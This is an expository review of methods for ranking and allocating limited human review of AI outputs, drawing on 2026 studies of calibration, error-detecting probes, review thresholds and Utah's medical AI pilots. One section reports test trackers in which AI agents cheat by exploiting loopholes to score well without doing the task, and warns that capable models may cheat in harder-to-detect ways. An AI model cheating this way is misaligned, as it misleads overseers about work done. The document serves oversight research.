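The item is now a single output, such as an answer or a change to a program. Its defect probability, p, is the chance that it is wrong. L is the harm if someone relies on a wrong output, and c is the reviewer's time. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the reviewer both catches an error and fixes it. Catching the error is enough in a factory, where an inspector can throw away a faulty bolt, but a reviewer who suspects that an answer is wrong may not know the right one. A reviewer who notices 80 percent of errors and can correct three-quarters of those has a d of 0.6.

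The ranking by review value, p × d × L / c, applies here too. A contract summary that is rarely wrong and slow to check can still rank above a customer email that is wrong more often, if an error in the summary would cause a far larger loss.

Machine-learning researchers have also studied this problem through classifiers with a *reject option*, which can decline to decide when they are unsure. According to Muric and Minton's *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), Bartlett and Wegkamp developed a theory of this in 2008 in which every refusal carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a refusal and 10 for an error, the classifier should refuse whenever the chance of an error is above 10 percent, which is the break-even rule again. In later work on *learning to defer*, a system learns to make predictions and, at the same time, to choose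 which cases to pass to a person. The 2026 papers are mostly about which outputs people should review, with the outputs taken as given.

### Which outputs are likely to be wrong

A ranking can help only if p differs between outputs, and it differs a great deal for current AI models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, some about images. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across all the models.

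That figure is a share of the errors, so calculating p for visual questions also requires knowing how many questions were visual. Suppose a queue has 1,000 outputs, 500 of which depend on reading an image. If 30 outputs are wrong and 73 percent of the errors are visual, then about 22 of the 500 visual outputs are wrong (4.4 percent), compared with eight of the other 500 (1.6 percent). If harm, reviewing time and d are the same for both kinds, a visual output has almost three times the review value.

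Visual tasks also differ in how often every model fails. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times on 2,876 visual items, and every model failed all three times on 16 percent of them. The share was 62 percent for counting and 25 percent for recognising contours. Asking a second model is an easy way to look for errors, but it is less reliable on items like these because the second model is likely to be wrong too. If it gives the same wrong answer, the output will look safe.

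Neither benchmark gives error rates that an organisation could use directly. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Their results on consistency are more useful for planning reviews. When the five best models had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average score fell to 85.8 percent. A reviewer who finds one answer correct therefore cannot assume that the model will get the next similar question right.

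### Ranking by what a reviewer can fix

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested whether a ranking should include more than p. They score each answer as

chance of being wrong × ease of repair × severity / cost of review.

This has the same form as p × d × L / c, with ease of repair in place of d. But d should also include the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong answer will notice the error, which this treats as certain.

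Park and colleagues built 720 answers from 120 facts in two public data sets, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims. They introduced one of five kinds of error into each answer in one half. The other half were correct answers in a similar style, so that a ranking could not succeed just by picking out odd phrasing. For each kind of error, they chose a severity from 1 to 3 and an ease of repair from 0 to 1. Ease of repair is the product of two judgements, whether the evidence shows what needs correcting and whether there is a single clear correction. Every review counted equally toward the limit.

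| Kind of error | Ease of repair | Severity | Product | Left unreviewed at a 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

The last column shows the results of ranking the answers by review value. It doesn't follow the products exactly, because the ranking also relied on an estimate of p for each answer and a guess about the kind of error.

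Park and colleagues used two main measures of what remained. The Wrong-Answer Exposure Ratio (WAER) is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed. Post-repair residual exposure (PRRE) is stricter. It treats a wrong answer as dealt with only if it was in the reviewed group and a fixed rule could repair it from the evidence:

PRRE = 1 − (wrong answers both reviewed and repairable) / (all wrong answers).

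With a budget of 20 percent, or 144 reviews, ranking by p alone gave a WAER of 0.605 and a PRRE of 0.881. Ranking by review value gave a WAER of 0.600 and a PRRE of 0.716. Both rankings sent about 144 wrong answers to review, but only about 43 of these were repairable when ranked by p alone, compared with about 102 when ranked by review value.

The near tie in WAER was almost inevitable. There were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, so at least 216 of them, or 60 percent, had to remain. Both rankings came close to this limit, so the estimate of p already separated wrong answers from right ones very well. Real queues contain fewer errors, so Park and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers from 5 to 30 percent. At 5 percent, the WAER was again almost equal (0.155 and 0.156), while the PRRE fell from 0.632 to 0.551. At 10 percent and above, ranking by review value was better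 on both measures.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Park and colleagues set the repair scores themselves and also wrote the rules that decide whether a repair succeeds. For instance, they gave wrong numbers the highest ease of repair, and every wrong number is repairable under their rules. A ranking that favours easy repairs is then bound to do well if it can distinguish the kinds of error. When Park and colleagues raised the two judgements behind each repair score by 0.2, ranking by review value lost its advantage over ranking by p, with a PRRE of 0.888 against 0.881. When they instead reworded the answers to remove telltale phrases, the advantage shrank by about half, from 0.165 to 0.077. Ranking by review value did almost as well as before, but ranking by p improved, with its PRRE falling from 0.881 to 0.798. Part of the original advantage therefore came from wording that made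 ranking by p perform worse.

No human reviewers took part. A panel of six AI models judged that 84 percent of a sample of repairs would reduce exposure to wrong answers, but this figure does not measure how often a person would notice the error or how long the repair would take.

Another objection to ranking by review value is that it can leave more of the severe errors unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted each unreviewed wrong answer by its severity, the share of harm left in the queue rose from 0.549 under ranking by p to 0.668 under ranking by review value. The most severe errors were wrong conclusions, which had a low ease of repair and so often ranked below wrong numbers.

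Whether this is a mistake depends on what reviewers can do. If they can only correct answers, time spent on an error they cannot correct is wasted. But a reviewer who cannot find the right conclusion may still be able to block the wrong one, a benefit PRRE doesn't count. If reviewers can block any wrong answer, d is the same for every kind of error, and the ranking should use p × L, which puts wrong conclusions first. An organisation therefore has to decide what counts as fixing an output before it can estimate d.

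The formula does not always increase the severity-weighted share. In a smaller trial with 200 answers and an AI model's estimates of p, ranking by all the factors lowered the share from 0.688 to 0.643. Ranking by p multiplied only by ease of repair raised it to 0.774.

### Choosing thresholds for review

Muric and Minton consider systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two database records refer to the same person. The system gives each item a score, s, the estimated probability that the answer is yes. The answer is automatically yes above an upper threshold and no below a lower one, and a person decides everything in between.

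If errors in both directions are equally harmful, the best automatic answer is yes when s is above 0.5 and no when it is below. The chance that this answer is wrong is the smaller of s and 1 − s. Muric and Minton assume that scores are calibrated and reviewers are always right, so this is also the average number of errors that a review prevents. It is largest when s is 0.5, so a limited number of reviews should go to the items with scores closest to 0.5, which amounts to ranking by p when everything else is equal.

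Muric and Minton mention that errors may have unequal costs, but they leave this case to others. The break-even rule shows how unequal costs would change the thresholds for review. Suppose a wrong yes costs 9, a wrong no costs 1, and a review costs 0.3. For an item with score s, an automatic yes costs 9 × (1 − s) on average and an automatic no costs s. A review is worthwhile when both are above 0.3, which happens when s is between 0.30 and 0.967. If both kinds of error cost 1, the range is 0.30 to 0.70. Accepting an item with a score of 0.95 carries a 5 percent chance of error, so the item should be reviewed under the unequal costs but accepted automatically under the equal ones.

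Muric and Minton simulated batches of 10,000 items, with scores clustered near 0 and 1, to see how results improve with more review. They measured F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true yeses that the system finds. Reviewing 20 percent of the items raised the best achievable F1 to about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. Optimising for F1 also changes which items to review, because the cutoff that maximises it is usually below 0.5.

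Muric and Minton then applied the method to scores from their company's own record-matching system. The expected F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3 percent of the items under review. They did not have the correct labels for these items and calculated F1 from the scores themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. A wrong match with a score of 0.99 would count as a 99 percent success in that calculation. They accordingly present the result as a demonstration that the procedure runs on real scores.

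The objective as written is also flawed because it counts only correct yes answers. Automatically answering yes to nearly everything would maximise it with almost no review. A footnote suggests counting all correct decisions instead, which solves the problem.

The two main assumptions, that scores are calibrated and that reviewers are always right, can both fail in ways that affect the thresholds. If 1,000 automatically accepted answers each have a score of 0.99, about ten should be wrong. If only 95 percent are actually right, 50 are wrong, and nobody reviews them. Extra reviews by a perfect reviewer can waste time but never make decisions worse, whereas a fallible reviewer can add errors. Suppose a reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and decides without seeing the system's answer. Sending that reviewer an item with a calibrated score of 0.95 lowers the chance of a correct decision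 from 95 to 90 percent.

### When poor calibration does harm

A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites findings that language models are systematically overconfident in reasoning tasks.

An overconfident model can still rank outputs well. Gulati and Wunder point out in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) that when the number of reviews is fixed and reviewers start with the least trustworthy outputs, only the order of the scores matters. If a model states half the true chance of error for every output, reviewers see the same outputs in the same order as they would if it stated the true chances.

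This is true of a ranking by p alone, but a ranking that includes harm also depends on the size of p. Suppose output A has a 20 percent chance of being wrong and an L of 100, and output B has a 5 percent chance and an L of 500. The expected losses are 20 and 25, so B should come first. Now suppose the scores are the squares of the true probabilities, 0.04 and 0.0025. A still correctly has the higher score, but the estimated losses are 4 and 1.25, so A wrongly comes first. An organisation also needs calibrated probabilities to apply the break-even rule or to decide how much reviewing time to buy.

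Gulati and Wunder give a formula for the error rate among the outputs that nobody reviews. If a share e of all outputs are wrong, reviewers check a share b, and these checks include a share R of the errors, then the error rate in the remainder is

e × (1 − R) / (1 − b).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers check the 50 ranked first. If those 50 include 30 errors, 70 remain among the 950 unchecked answers, an error rate of 7.4 percent. A ranking that puts 40 errors in the first 50 lowers that rate to 6.3 percent.

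They used this approach to compare two ways of scoring three small open models' answers to mathematics problems. One was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The other was a *probe*, a simple classifier they trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations during the same judgement. When reviewers could check 5 percent of the answers, the probe's ranking gave them 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the "yes" probability did across six comparisons, with a median of 7.4.

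A common way to compare such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the average share of errors found across all budgets from 0 to 100 percent. It therefore gives equal weight to a 5 percent budget and an 80 percent budget. In one of the six comparisons, the AUROC figures did not reliably differ, but the probe's ranking captured 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at a 5 percent budget. Comparing scores at the actual budget is therefore a better way to choose one for a review queue.

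### Errors that look safe

Miscalibration is most damaging when it gives some wrong answers a lower p than safer outputs. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) studied such errors in three small open models, using questions about company filings. Each model answered each question once, then up to eight more times. Wang called the original answer confident if all eight later answers matched it. Between 15 and 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

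Wang then ranked all the answers for review and looked at the top 20 percent. One ranking used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, and another used a probe. On average, a random 20 percent of the answers would contain 20 percent of the confident errors.

| Model | Confident errors reviewed, model's own estimate | Confident errors reviewed, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 40% |
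| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 33% |

The models' own estimates were therefore hardly better than chance at finding confident errors in two cases and much worse than chance in the third. They were more useful for finding errors in general. For Qwen3-8B, the top 20 percent of answers contained 37 percent of all errors when ranked by the model's own estimate and 45 percent when ranked by the probe. About 30 percent of this model's answers were wrong, so if reviewers checked the top 200 of 1,000 answers and missed no errors among them, they would catch about 111 errors using the model's estimate and 135 using the probe.

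A probe requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies that use a model through an outside provider usually don't have. Wang's results also cover only numerical questions and models much smaller than the leading ones.

A constructed example shows how such errors add escapes. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 outputs with equal L and equal reviewing time, and reviewers fix every error they see. The outputs fall into three groups:

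| Group | Outputs | True p | Scored p | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart readings | 200 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60 |
| Hesitant text answers | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 40 |
| Routine text answers | 600 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 12 |

Only the chart readings have the wrong score. This kind of error is plausible with images. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, every model in a test of recognising things in pictures gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. But those models are now several generations old.

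With 200 reviews and correct probabilities, reviewers would check all the chart readings and catch 60 errors, leaving 52 escapes. With the scores in the table, they check the hesitant text answers first and catch 40, leaving 72. The miscalibration adds 20 escapes, an increase of 38 percent, without any change in the number of reviews. The result for other budgets is as follows:

| Reviews | Escapes with correct p | Escapes with scored p | Added by miscalibration | Escapes the scores predict |
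|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 92 | 10 | 42 |
| 200 | 52 | 72 | 20 | 22 |
| 300 | 32 | 42 | 10 | 17 |
| 400 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Miscalibration adds the most escapes when reviewers have just enough time to check one of the two risky groups. With 400 reviews, they check both groups, so the order of the groups makes no difference. If reviewers fixed only 80 percent of the errors they saw, miscalibration would add 16 escapes instead of 20 at 200 reviews.

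A manager might not notice, because after 200 reviews the scores imply that 22 errors remain (last column), when there are really 72. The reviewers' results wouldn't reveal the problem either, since reviewers find errors in 20 percent of the text answers they check, exactly as the scores predicted. A random check of 20 chart readings would reveal it, by finding about six errors where the scores predict one. Random checks also work as a remedy for selective observation in other settings.

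The average gap between scored and true probabilities is a poor measure of this damage. Here it is 0.05, because 200 of the 1,000 outputs are off by 0.25. If the model had instead scored every output at half its true probability, the average gap would have been slightly larger, at 0.056, but the ranking would have been correct and no extra defects would have escaped review.

### What happens when the data change

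A well-calibrated score may become unreliable when a model receives new kinds of questions. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method in which a model gives its confidence before and after it reasons. The method improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike those used in training, but the model's confidence still did not fully match its accuracy.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured how a change of language affects calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 for the probabilities that models assign to their own words, and 0.08 for a new method. The new method's mathematical guarantee about calibration doesn't hold after such a change.

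Probes have the same weakness, and the order of their scores also gets worse. When Wang trained a probe on one set of financial questions and used it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the confidence signals in the model's own output. Gulati and Wunder also found a drop for every model when they moved a probe between two sets of mathematics problems, although they also changed the models' numerical precision and the maximum answer length. An organisation that starts using AI for a new task therefore needs to check some outputs from that task before it relies on an old ranking.

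### A fixed rule compared with a learned ranking

If learned scores can fail on new data, a simple rule that needs no training may be attractive. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared learned scores with such a rule at the same review budgets in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. The paper is mainly about AI judges that pick a winner between two responses when the grading criteria conflict and nobody has said which matters more, but its comparison of review queues uses ratings from people. Each person compared two AI responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner.

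Pan and colleagues used an equally weighted average of the criteria to predict the overall winner. Of the 26,710 resulting verdicts, 487 (1.8 percent) were the opposite of the person's own choice, and these are the errors that a review should find.

Their rule selects a verdict for review if it depends on the exact weights of the criteria. Suppose there are four criteria, each with a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and the weights add up to one. If three criteria favour response A and one favours B, A wins even when B's criterion has the largest possible weight, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. If two favour A, one favours B and one is a tie, giving B's criterion the largest possible weight produces a draw at 0.4 each, so the verdict goes to review.

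There were 2,222 such verdicts, 8.32 percent of the total, and they contained 263 of the 487 errors. Their error rate was 11.8 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for all the others. A statistical model trained on 18,674 earlier verdicts did almost exactly as well with the same number of reviews, but not with other numbers:

| Share reviewed | Errors included, rule | Errors included, rule with ordering | Errors included, learned ranking |
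|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| 5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| 8.32% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| 20% | 59.9% | 74.2% | 76.3% |

The near tie occurs at 8.32 percent, the budget that suits the rule best because it matches the size of the group the rule selects. The rule doesn't rank verdicts within that group, so reviewers with a smaller budget check a random part of it. It doesn't rank the remaining verdicts either, so it can't guide any reviews beyond the group. The third column shows a version that continues with the other verdicts in which the criteria conflict. This addition closes most of the gap at 20 percent without any training.

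The learned ranking has a clearer advantage over the rule if a verdict also counts as an error when the person called the comparison a tie. This definition gives 2,035 errors. At a budget of 8.32 percent, the learned ranking's queue included 32 percent of them and the rule's queue included 24 percent. The learned ranking was also ahead at all the other budgets. Pan and colleagues had trained a separate version of it for this definition of error, while the rule was the same for both definitions.

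The experiment counts the errors that enter a queue but does not test how many a reviewer would correct. Each error is a disagreement with a person's preference, so a reviewer with different preferences might not recognise it as a mistake. Still, the result suggests that an organisation with no past reviews can start with the cases its own rules do not settle, then train a ranking once it has enough review results.

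### Testing a change to the queue

An existing queue may miss new kinds of error, but an untested replacement could be worse. In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) propose using a small part of the review budget to test whether a replacement would be better. They tried this on software that classifies network traffic as harmless or as an attack, and removed one type of attack from the training data so that it would be unfamiliar to the software. Such software can be confident that an unfamiliar attack is harmless, and a queue that starts with the least certain cases will then miss it.

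Their method, PairAudit, starts with that ordinary queue, then looks outside it for cases whose classification is unusual given the classifications of related traffic. A harmless server surrounded by suspicious devices may be normal, for example, so the method compares each case with the usual patterns for cases with similar features. The most unusual cases become candidates to replace up to a third of the queue.

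The method pairs each candidate with a case in the original queue that it would replace. Reviewers check both cases in a random sample of pairs and record which ones the software misclassified. A pair counts in favour of the swap if only the candidate was misclassified, and against it if only the case from the original queue was. Pairs with two errors or none count as ties. The method adopts the rest of the swap if at least three pairs were not ties and the estimated probability that the swap will correct more errors is at least 95 percent. It rejects the swap if that probability falls below 5 percent. Otherwise, reviewers check more pairs, using up to about half the budget, and keep the original queue if the result is still unclear.

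With a budget of 1,000 reviews, there are 333 candidates. The reviewers first check 25 pairs, using 50 reviews. If they can then decide, they check the other 308 cases from the winning side and 642 from the part of the queue that was not in question. The test displaces only 25 cases, because the reviewers would have checked one member of each pair anyway.

Tao and Jiang set the budget at 10 percent of the cases in each of four main tests. The table shows the average number of errors corrected, including those found during the paired checks. Trust Score is an older method that ranks cases by how well similar training examples support the classification.

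| Unfamiliar attack | Reviews | Least certain first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| DoS Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 |

With PairAudit, reviewers corrected between 21 and 77 percent more errors than with the ordinary queue, improving on it in all four tests. Trust Score did better than PairAudit in two tests but worse than the ordinary queue in the other two. Reviewers using PairAudit sometimes corrected fewer familiar errors. In the RDOS test, they corrected 461 more errors on the unfamiliar attack but 121 fewer on known types of traffic.

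The paired checks led to the swap in all 21,600 runs of these four tests, so they never prevented a bad decision. They did prevent one in a separate control on a physics co-authorship network, where the proposed swap was harmful. Reviewers there would have corrected 1,120 errors with the original queue and 863 if they had adopted the swap without a test. With PairAudit, which rejected the swap after 66 reviews in every run, they corrected 1,097, which was 23 fewer than with the original queue but 234 more than with the untested swap.

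The method should carry over most easily to AI outputs that have natural neighbours, such as answers drawn from the same document, but Tao and Jiang did not test it on such outputs. They chose the four main tasks in retrospect, which may have favoured their method. They also assume that every review takes the same time, every correction is worth the same, and reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers often missed the confident errors in the candidates, the paired checks would understate the benefit of the swap and could cause it to be rejected.

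## Human checking of AI systems whose reliability must be learned, 2025 and 2026

An organisation that uses several AI systems for many tasks must choose which outputs to review and how to divide its reviewers' time between the systems. It often has to divide that time before it knows how reliable each system is, which it learns mainly through the same scarce human checks.

### How much AI systems differ

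In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of tests on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. One test measures how often an agent cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

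With differences this large, checking the same share of every model's work wastes effort. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 runs from each of these three models, has time to check 1,500, and detects all cheating in the runs it checks. Checking 500 runs from each model would find about 339 cases of cheating. Checking all of the Gemini runs and half of the Claude runs would find about 649. Giving the Gemini model's work to one of the other models might be better still.

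A low rate of cheating can also add up. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, notes that agents get such chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 1,000 chances a week would cheat about eight times.

Published rates are only a starting point for estimating p, because they depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan recorded cheating by Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent of runs. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the same model had a rate of 11 percent, and the next lowest rate was 39 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The ranking of models also changes with the type of failure. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but two other Google models were the best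 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

The harm from defects may change even if the defect rate doesn't. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. Suppose the defect rate p stays at 5 percent, while the chance d that a check catches a defect falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the loss L from a missed defect rises from 500 to 1,000. A check still prevents an expected loss of 20, but the expected loss left after checking rises from 5 to 30.

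### Dividing human labels between tasks

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a company that uses AI for many tasks and can afford only a limited number of human labels, which are people's own answers to cases the AI has also answered. The company wants an accurate average for each task, such as the average rating implied by customers' reviews.

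The labels correct the AI's average. Suppose an AI scores 100,000 reviews and gives them an average of 4.0 out of 5. People then score a random 100 of these reviews and give them an average of 3.6, while the AI's average for the same 100 is 3.9. The people's scores alone suggest 3.6 for the whole set. But the AI's scores suggest that the sample was slightly worse than the rest, so the corrected estimate is

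3.6 + λ × (4.0 − 3.9),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the AI's scores follow people's. If λ is 1, the estimate is 3.7. If λ is 0, the company ignores the AI.

The remaining uncertainty depends on the variance of (human answer − λ × AI answer), with λ chosen to make it as small as possible. Ye and colleagues call this variance the task's *rectification difficulty*, A. With n labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is about A / n. If w is the importance of the task, the company should minimise the total of w × A / n over all tasks. One more label reduces a task's term by about w × A / n² and costs c, so the best plan makes w × A / (c × n²) equal across tasks. The number of labels for each task is then proportional to

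√(w × A / c).

Hall and colleagues' formula for inspecting the layers of a chip has a square root for the same reason. If two equally important tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1 and the company can buy 30 labels, it should buy 20 for the first and 10 for the second. The total squared error is then 0.30, compared with 0.33 for an equal split.

The company does not know A in advance, so the method learns it while spending the budget. It starts by collecting a few labels for every task, three in the experiments. For each task, it calculates λ and A from the labels so far and adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as labels accumulate. The next label goes to the task with the highest value of

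w × (A + margin) / (c × n²).

The method updates that task's λ and A with the new label and repeats the comparison until the budget runs out. A company that collects labels in daily batches can update once per batch. Without the margin, a task whose first three labels happened to be identical would appear to have no uncertainty and might never receive another label.

Ye and colleagues prove a limit on the extra error caused by having to learn A. For a large enough budget B, the expected total error is at most a constant times ln(B) / B² above the minimum that a planner who knew every A could achieve. That minimum shrinks only in proportion to 1/B, so the excess becomes a negligible share of the total as B grows. The proof covers averages of answers within a fixed range and uses a different margin from the one in the experiments.

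### Results on simulated tasks and a real survey

In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, the method's expected error was 3.4 percent above the minimum, compared with 36.4 percent for an equal split. The method needed up to 22.7 percent fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy.

The gain was much smaller on real data. Ye and colleagues used 68 survey questions, each answered by 651 to 2,058 people. GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, had predicted each person's answers from their profile. The method saved at most 4.5 percent of the labels. With fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate.

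One reason is that the ideal number of labels grows only with the square root of a question's difficulty. The hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, so it needed only about three times as many labels. With 2,000 labels, even a planner who knew every question's difficulty would have had an error only 9 percent lower than with an equal split. Another reason is that the method uses the same labels to estimate the answers and to decide where the next label goes. If the first answers to a yes-or-no question are mostly "yes" by chance, the question looks easy, and the method moves on to other questions while its estimate for this one is still poor.

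The method did better when Ye and colleagues gave the questions different importance and costs. In some of these constructed cases, its error was up to 40 percent lower than that of an equal split. A company whose tasks are about equally important and difficult can therefore divide its labels equally and lose little.

The human answers were also unreliable. People's later answers to the same questions agreed with their earlier ones at an average of 0.817, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. The AI's predictions agreed with the later answers at 0.757. Some of the apparent AI error in such a comparison is therefore due to people's inconsistency.

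### Accurate estimates and caught errors need different plans

An AI that scores every review exactly one point too high is always wrong, but its rectification difficulty is zero because the error is constant. The company can find the error from a few labels and subtract it from the average. If someone relies on the uncorrected individual scores, every one is an escape.

Estimating error rates and catching errors also call for different ways of dividing the checks. Suppose an AI performs two tasks, each with thousands of outputs, and has an error rate of 20 percent on the first and 2 percent on the second. Reviewers have time for 500 checks and never miss an error. To estimate both error rates as accurately as possible, the organisation should divide the checks in proportion to √(p × (1 − p)), where p is a task's error rate. That means about 370 checks for the first task and 130 for the second,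 which would find about 77 errors. To catch as many errors as possible, it should use all 500 checks on the first task, which would find about 100.

An organisation estimating reliability spreads its checks across both tasks because each further check of a task improves the estimate less than the one before. If it only wants to catch errors, the 500th check of a random output from the first task is as likely to find one as the first check was, so it has no reason to check the second task until it has checked every output from the first. Concentrating the checks this way teaches it nothing about the second task. In this example, using 130 checks on the second task avoids this but catches 23 fewer errors.

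The difference is greatest for very unreliable systems. If 95 percent of a system's outputs are wrong, a small sample is enough to show that it is unreliable, but catching the errors would require checking nearly every output.

### Sending part of a judgement to a person

A person can sometimes check part of an AI's output. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies this for peer review, in which researchers judge whether a paper is good enough to publish. The study divides the judgement into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. An AI scores every aspect, a person scores only a few, and a statistical model combines the scores to predict the paper's overall rating.

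The rule for choosing aspects looks at the part of the human score that the AI's scores cannot predict. An aspect is worth sending to a person if this part varies a lot between papers and has a strong effect on the overall rating. In the simplest version, the value of asking about one aspect is

(effect on the rating)² × (variance of the unpredictable part).

Suppose one extra unit on aspect X raises the rating by 4 points, and the unpredictable part of X has a standard deviation of 0.2. The value of scoring X is then 4² × 0.2² = 0.64. If aspect Y has a larger effect of 6 points but a standard deviation of only 0.05, the value of scoring it is 6² × 0.05² = 0.09. The person should therefore score X.

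Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They measured the average gap between the predicted rating and the reviewers' average, which was on a scale from 1 to 10. The results for GPT-5-mini were as follows:

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| AI's own overall rating | 1.87 |
| AI's scores on ten aspects | 0.70 |
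| Reviewers' scores on ten aspects | 0.481 |
| AI's scores on ten aspects and reviewers' scores on three | 0.475 |

The AI's overall judgement was far too generous. It recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Its scores on the separate aspects were still useful once the statistical model had learned how they related to the reviewers' ratings. Two other models gave similar results, with errors no more than 0.013 above those from the reviewers' ten scores.

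For every paper, the rule chose the rigour of claims and evidence, originality, and significance, so a fixed checklist would have done just as well here. Other plausible ways of choosing were much worse. Picking two or three aspects at random raised the error by 0.08 to 0.17, and picking the two on which the AI and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree most raised it by 0.08 to 0.14. A large disagreement is not necessarily a reason to ask a person, because a statistical model can correct a constant gap by itself.

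These figures are probably optimistic. Tan and colleagues used an AI to extract the aspect scores from old reviews rather than asking reviewers for them, and the same reviewers had given the ratings that the model was predicting. In a stricter test, they used one reviewer's aspect scores to predict the average rating of the others. Three aspects then gave 89 to 95 percent of the improvement from all ten, down from 94 to 98 percent. Tan and colleagues also make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper however many aspects they score.

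The rule can overlook aspects that are rarely relevant but very important when they are. At most 3.8 percent of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human scores for it hardly varied and the rule never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge. Requiring an ethics score added one question per paper and barely changed the predictions.

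### Why agreement is not detection

To judge how useful a check is, an organisation also needs to know how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors. Utah's trials of AI in medicine show why this is hard to measure. The state temporarily waives some of its rules for companies that test AI under supervision. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four of these pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

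Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians review its decisions for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

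Human Progress instead reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent of the same recommendations. If 91 percent is the average for a single physician, the two figures imply that the physicians disagreed with each other in about 12 percent of these cases. In those disagreements, at least one physician was mistaken or the right decision was unclear. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, and in 31 percent of those the reviewing physician thought it had been too cautious.

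None of these figures is a detection probability. A physician who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI every time. The Utah Department of Commerce uses agreement to decide when Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, can move to monthly random samples. Physicians must first agree with more than 98 percent of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

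Suppose 3 percent of the AI's decisions are wrong and physicians never object to a correct one. Physicians who catch 90 percent of the errors will agree with 97.3 percent of the decisions on average, so the AI will probably fail the first test. Physicians who catch only 30 percent of the errors will agree with 99.1 percent, so the AI could pass both tests. Careless reviewing therefore makes the AI look better and allows reviewing to stop sooner.

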